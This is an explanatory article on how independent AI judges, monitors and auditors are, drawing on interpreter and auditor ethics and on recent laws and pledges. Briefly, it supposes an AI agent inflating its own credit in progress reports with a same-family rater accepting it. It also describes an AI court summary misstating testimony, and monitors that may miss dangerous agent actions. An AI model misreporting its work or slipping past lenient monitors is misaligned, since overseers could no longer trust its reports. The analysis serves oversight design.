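$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.35^2) + 0.10 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.83$$

The strong judge would do better alone. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges improved the majority's accuracy. If the engineer requires every judge to approve, the weak judges can't outvote the strong one when it spots a flaw, but any of them can still block sound work.

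## How do developers and auditors handle these conflicts?

The engineer can choose a second judge by measuring which flaws it misses. Courts and financial regulators mostly restrict ties that people can check in advance, such as an interpreter's family relationship to a witness or an auditor's shares in the company it audits. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for auditors of AI developers, but those auditors may rely on AI models to read the evidence.

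### Court interpreters

A court interpreter works for people who mostly can't check the translation. The code of ethics of the US National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT) requires interpreters to convey what a speaker says without additions or omissions. This bars an interpreter from making a witness sound more certain or sympathetic than she was.

The code also requires interpreters to stay impartial and to tell the court and all parties about any conflict of interest. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, but the parties want opposite outcomes, so at least one has a reason to object to a biased interpreter. If the court records the original speech, a party can also have a second interpreter check a disputed passage. An English-only transcript wouldn't allow this, because it contains only the first interpreter's version.

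NAJIT's *Let's Test Your Ethics* (2026) describes a fictional case in which these protections fail. A courthouse tries out AI summaries of interpreted hearings, and court staff say clearly that these aren't official records. A defendant testifies about suspecting that a weapon might be present, but the summary states that the defendant admitted knowing about it. When the interpreter points this out, an attorney replies that it is close enough. The interpreter did nothing wrong, but the lawyers are relying on a false account from the AI, another intermediary, which the interpreters' rules don't cover.

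### Financial auditors

Investors can't inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on an auditor, whom the company pays. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on auditor independence bars auditors from owning shares in a client, because a bad report would then cost them money. Their fee may not depend on what they find, for much the same reason. They also may not keep the client's books or provide certain other services, because they would then be checking their own work.

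An auditor with no stake in the company could still approve its mistakes if both had learned accounting from the same faulty textbook, and none of these limits would help. That is probably a minor problem among accountants, but AI models from different companies often miss the same flaws.

### Claude's rating of Claude's work

Developers often use their own models as judges. A Claude model reviews the commands of Claude agents in Claude Code, and another graded the reports in the NLA audit. In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

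The index places research tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to work this out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

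Claude might be biased when it judges whether a task was closely directed or supervised. For example, a Claude agent may give itself more credit in a progress report than a person would give it, and the Claude model that rates the task may accept that account. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, a constant bias can't explain most of the increase, because it would have raised February's figure too. A bias that grows with the amount of Claude-written text in the records could explain more of it, since there was probably more such text by August.

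Disclosure alerts readers to the possible bias but doesn't show how large it is. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. The validators could rate a sample of tasks by hand, without seeing Claude's ratings, and have an unrelated model rate the same records. If the validators put far fewer tasks at AL4 than Claude did, the 26% would be too high. If the unrelated model agreed with Claude but the validators didn't, replacing Claude with that model as the rater wouldn't solve the problem.

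An automatic record can be a better check than another opinion. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read each session and label its purpose, then compared the labels with data on whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes. The figure doesn't cover sessions that the model labelled as something else, some of which may also have changed code. No equally simple record shows whether a person directed a task closely or only supervised it.

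### From 100,000 transcripts to 50

Anthropic also reported on the models that monitor its own agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in a month. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was lenient. Telling which would require an estimate of the dangerous actions it let through.

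A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach people, and models make the final decision on the rest. If the reviewing models are also Claude models, they may share the agents' blind spots.

Suppose an automated review passes 15 of a week's 20 serious flagged transcripts to people and dismisses the other 5, along with about 100,000 that are not serious. If staff read 50 of the dismissed transcripts at random each week, they would find a serious one about once in 400 weeks. They would learn more by planting transcripts with known misconduct and counting how many reach a person.

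### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers may have to start from a developer's own account of its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and questions, and because METR's earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected to Anthropic's use of a summary to present the evidence. The R&D Automation Index relies less on people's impressions of their work, but it relies on Claude's judgment instead.

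METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* rates a claim's analytical rigour and the adequacy of the information separately from whether METR agrees with the claim. This is useful because a reviewer may believe a developer's conclusion for other reasons and still find that the developer hasn't provided enough evidence for it.

Embedded evaluators should have more access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what employees have. Raj adds that they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. The news agency ANI reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 that his company would match the commitment. Press accounts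 of the two pledges don't define independence for the evaluators or for any AI models they use.

Evaluators with that much access will probably need AI models to read all the material. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading. Evaluators with an employee's access to Anthropic's systems may well use Claude the same way. It would help if the pledges guaranteed them the right to bring another model.

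### Illinois: annual audits

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits of "large frontier developers", the bigger companies that build the most capable models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first such requirement in any US state. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The law firm Latham & Watkins contrasts this with the laws in California and New York, which only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

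*SB0315*, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the results. The auditor's report must list the personnel involved and any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

The audit provisions define independence for the auditor but don't mention the auditor's AI tools. An auditor who used a model to read the developer's records would arguably have to disclose this in the description of methods. But a model isn't personnel, so the auditor might not have to list the model's ties to the developer as a conflict.

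Another provision could push auditors towards the developer's own model. To protect its secrets, a developer may require the auditor to read materials on its premises, and may restrict copying or removing them. The auditor might then be unable to send logs to another company's model, while the developer's model is available on site. Installing an open model on a computer at the developer's site could solve this. The law entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need, but the audit provisions don't expressly allow them to bring their own software.

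The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. If a developer redacted the description of the auditor's AI tools as a trade secret, it would have to give a reason, but outsiders could not judge how good the tools were.

### California: a register of auditors

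California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may carry out AI audits required by state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the governor signed the bill on the same day as SB 813, which covers how third-party organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

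This law defines the auditor's independence more broadly than the Illinois law does. Auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not evaluate a system or process that they designed or operated for the company. An auditor may not assign someone to the audit who had a major role in the same subject at the company within the past 12 months, and people working on the audit may not look for a job at the company during it. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from accepting such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law does not.

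The law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so the ban on evaluating one's own work doesn't directly apply to a model. If an auditor had GPT-5.6 Sol review transcripts of the model's own work, the model would be checking itself, but the auditor would not be evaluating its own work.

Two other requirements could be more useful for AI tools. Registered auditors must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their procedures, and an auditor could use this to report how many known flaws its AI judge misses. Each audit report must also describe material gaps in the evidence, which could include records that only a model has read. The law doesn't specifically require either disclosure.

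### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording that requires the outside auditor to be "independent" but doesn't define the term. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed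 auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the auditor can use the company's own model as a judge. The signatories plan to meet to agree on standards, which could include rules about using models as judges.

| Measure | Status | Independence of the auditor | Independence of the auditor's AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | No definition reported | No definition reported |
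| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Defined by financial interest and payment | Not defined |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | Defined by relationships, own work and employment | Not defined |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Required but not defined | Not defined |

Federal rules may change this before the Illinois audits begin. According to DLA Piper, independent audits are under consideration in a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act". Illinois could let developers comply with its law by following a federal one if the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

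### Which human rules work for AI models?

Disclosure also applies to AI models, but it needs to be more detailed than for people. An interpreter knows if she is married to the defendant, but an auditor may not know whether another company's model helped to train the one under review. At a minimum, an auditor could name the model and version it used, its developer, the records it read and the instructions it received. Someone also needs the power to act on this information. The opposing party in court can ask for another interpreter, but a reader of a redacted audit report can't demand that the auditor use another model.

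Recording may work even better for models than for people. A second interpreter can check a recording, but the first will remember her earlier version if she hears the testimony again. An auditor can give the same log to the same model in a new conversation, or to a different model, as often as necessary. This works only if the auditor keeps the log as well as the verdict. California's law requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least 10 years. The original model may no longer be available by then, but another could still judge the same evidence.

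Rules about who owns the judge model are less useful than testing it on known flaws. They are worth keeping because they reduce the risk that a company adjusts a judge to favour its own products. But models from different companies share some errors, so the auditor would still have to test the judge.

A related model is sometimes better at interpreting a system's internal state, so a ban on checking one's own work would sometimes prevent auditors from using the better interpreter. A narrower ban could cover only verdicts, so auditors could still use a related model for descriptions.

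The ban on fees that depend on results doesn't translate directly, since nobody pays a model for a favourable verdict. But a developer can get much the same benefit by trying several judges and reporting the most favourable score. Suppose five judges are fair on average, and each one's score for a system varies around the correct value with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$ points. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the five scores will on average exceed the correct value by

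$$1.16\,\sigma \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

No judge in this example is biased, and no money depends on the result. An auditor could prevent the problem by naming the judge before anyone sees a score, or by requiring the developer to report all five scores.
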